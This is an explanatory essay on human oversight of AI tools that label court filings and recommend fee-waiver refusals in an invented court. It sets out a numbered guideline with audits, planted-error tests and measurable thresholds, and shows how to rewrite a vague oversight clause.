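In 2019, Brent Mittelstadt argued that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI. Medicine relies on shared aims, long-standing professional norms, proven methods for applying principles and legal accountability, and he argued that AI development largely lacks these supports. A company can therefore sign a statement about fairness without changing its practices.

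Courts are better placed than software companies on this point. Judges have professional duties, they normally give reasons in public, and a higher court can correct them. These safeguards do not bind the vendor, and much of this protection does not apply to a clerk processing waivers. The vendor's duties therefore have to be in the contract. The Council on Criminal Justice wants contracts to include enforceable performance standards and rights to audit the system and end the agreement. Specialised bodies may also be needed to govern AI in criminal justice, as argued in Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice*, which came from a team that worked with the Council's task force.

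Principles are still useful once detailed rules exist. If a filing rule causes defences to be lost even when everyone follows it correctly, a clerk can cite the right to be heard as a reason to question it. Without that principle, the clerk could show that the rule was inconvenient but not that it was wrong.

Once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. This happened with the notice targets in Australia's Robodebt scheme, and it could happen with well-meant targets for Tool B. If clerks had to override at least 4% of refusals, they could meet the target by overturning the wrong ones, and if every review had to last ten minutes, they could open a file and do something else until the time was up.

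A court can reduce this problem by pairing measures that catch opposite errors, such as the number of wrong refusals that clerks miss and the number of correct refusals they overturn. A clerk who refuses everyone or grants everyone will then do badly on one of the two. Somebody other than the clerk's manager should do the counting, and the results should not affect anyone's appraisal. If the court doesn't measure accuracy, it will still count cases closed per day, and staff will put that visible figure ahead of accuracy.

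### A guideline for Tools A and B

The following guideline is for an invented court in a country where the law allows Tool B to grant waivers automatically. The numbers are starting points for the court to test.

1. **New functions.** The registry manager keeps a list of what each tool may produce and what staff may use it for. If a tool produces anything else, or staff find another use for it, the manager switches that function off within one working day. It stays off until the court has classified it.
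2. **Missing defences.** Before the court gives judgment against someone who seems not to have replied, a clerk searches for anything that person has filed and opens all unmatched filings. The case system blocks the judgment until the clerk records the search.
3. **Label audit.** Each month the audit officer labels 80 random filings without seeing Tool A's answers. If four or more of the tool's labels are wrong, the officer records the result and suspends automatic labelling that day.
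4. **Refusals.** Only a clerk may refuse a waiver. The clerk reads the evidence and records a provisional view, with the document that supports it, before the software shows Tool B's recommendation. The software will not issue a refusal without this record.
5. **Time.** No clerk reviews more than 12 waiver applications a day, and the software logs the number. If any application has waited ten working days, the registry manager assigns more staff within a week and may not raise the limit.
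6. **Letters.** Every refusal letter lists the figures the clerk relied on, their sources and the rule the applicant did not meet. Each month the audit officer compares 20 letters with their files and records any gaps. The court reissues an incomplete letter and, where the law allows, restarts the applicant's deadline.
7. **Repeated errors.** A clerk who finds that Tool B has misread a payment logs the type of payment. After the second error of the same type, the registry manager turns off recommendations for all applications with that payment, and clerks re-examine earlier refusals.
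8. **Testing and renewal.** Each year the audit officer gives the clerks 100 files with planted errors, mixed with correct ones, and publishes the team's results. The guideline expires after 12 months unless the head of the court renews it in writing. If the clerks missed more than 30 errors, the head must change the review step first.

Each clause serves a value that a member of the public could recognise:

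| Clause | Value | Measure | Most the court accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legality | Unlisted functions in use after one working day | None |
| 2 | The right to be heard | Judgments without a recorded search | None |
| 3 | Accuracy | Wrong labels in the monthly sample | 3 of 80 |
| 4 | Individual attention | Refusals without an earlier provisional view | None |
| 5 | Speed and individual attention | Longest wait, and reviews per clerk per day | 10 working days, and 12 reviews |
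| 6 | An effective remedy | Incomplete letters in the monthly sample | None |
| 7 | Equal treatment | Misreadings of one type of payment | 1 |
| 8 | Accountability | Planted errors missed | 30 of 100 |

Apart from the reviews, most of this work takes little time. The label audit takes about eight hours a year and the planted errors about 67 hours. Checking 240 letters at five minutes each takes another 20 hours.

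Clause 7 is the weakest specification. It would catch the misread disability payments, but it would miss a group that no type of payment identifies, such as people who write poorly in the court's language. The court could add a yearly sample of applications that came with an interpreter's note. Clause 4 also has a gap, because a clerk can record a view without much thought, though the planted errors in clause 8 should reveal that.

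### Repairing a vague clause

Here is a clause of the kind that a committee can approve in five minutes:

> Staff should exercise appropriate oversight of AI-generated labels and correct errors promptly.

Nobody could show that a clerk had broken it. "Staff" might mean anyone, "appropriate" and "promptly" have no limits, and nothing happens if the errors continue. A repaired version is longer:

> A clerk who finds a wrong label corrects it before closing the filing and selects a reason from the menu. If the filing is a defence or an objection, the clerk also tells the registry manager the same day, and the manager stops any judgment or enforcement in the case. Each Friday the manager counts the corrections for each type of label. If a type has at least three times its usual number of corrections, the manager sends all filings of that type to a clerk until somebody has found the cause.

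The threshold of three times the usual number comes from a calculation. If staff correct 3,000 labels a year, spread evenly over ten types, each type gets about six corrections a week. An alarm set at twice that number, 12, would go off by chance for at least one type in nearly one week out of five, and the manager would soon start ignoring it. An alarm set at 18 would go off by chance only about once in 30 years, but a fault that raised a type's error rate from 3% to 10% would set it off in most weeks, provided that clerks noticed the errors.
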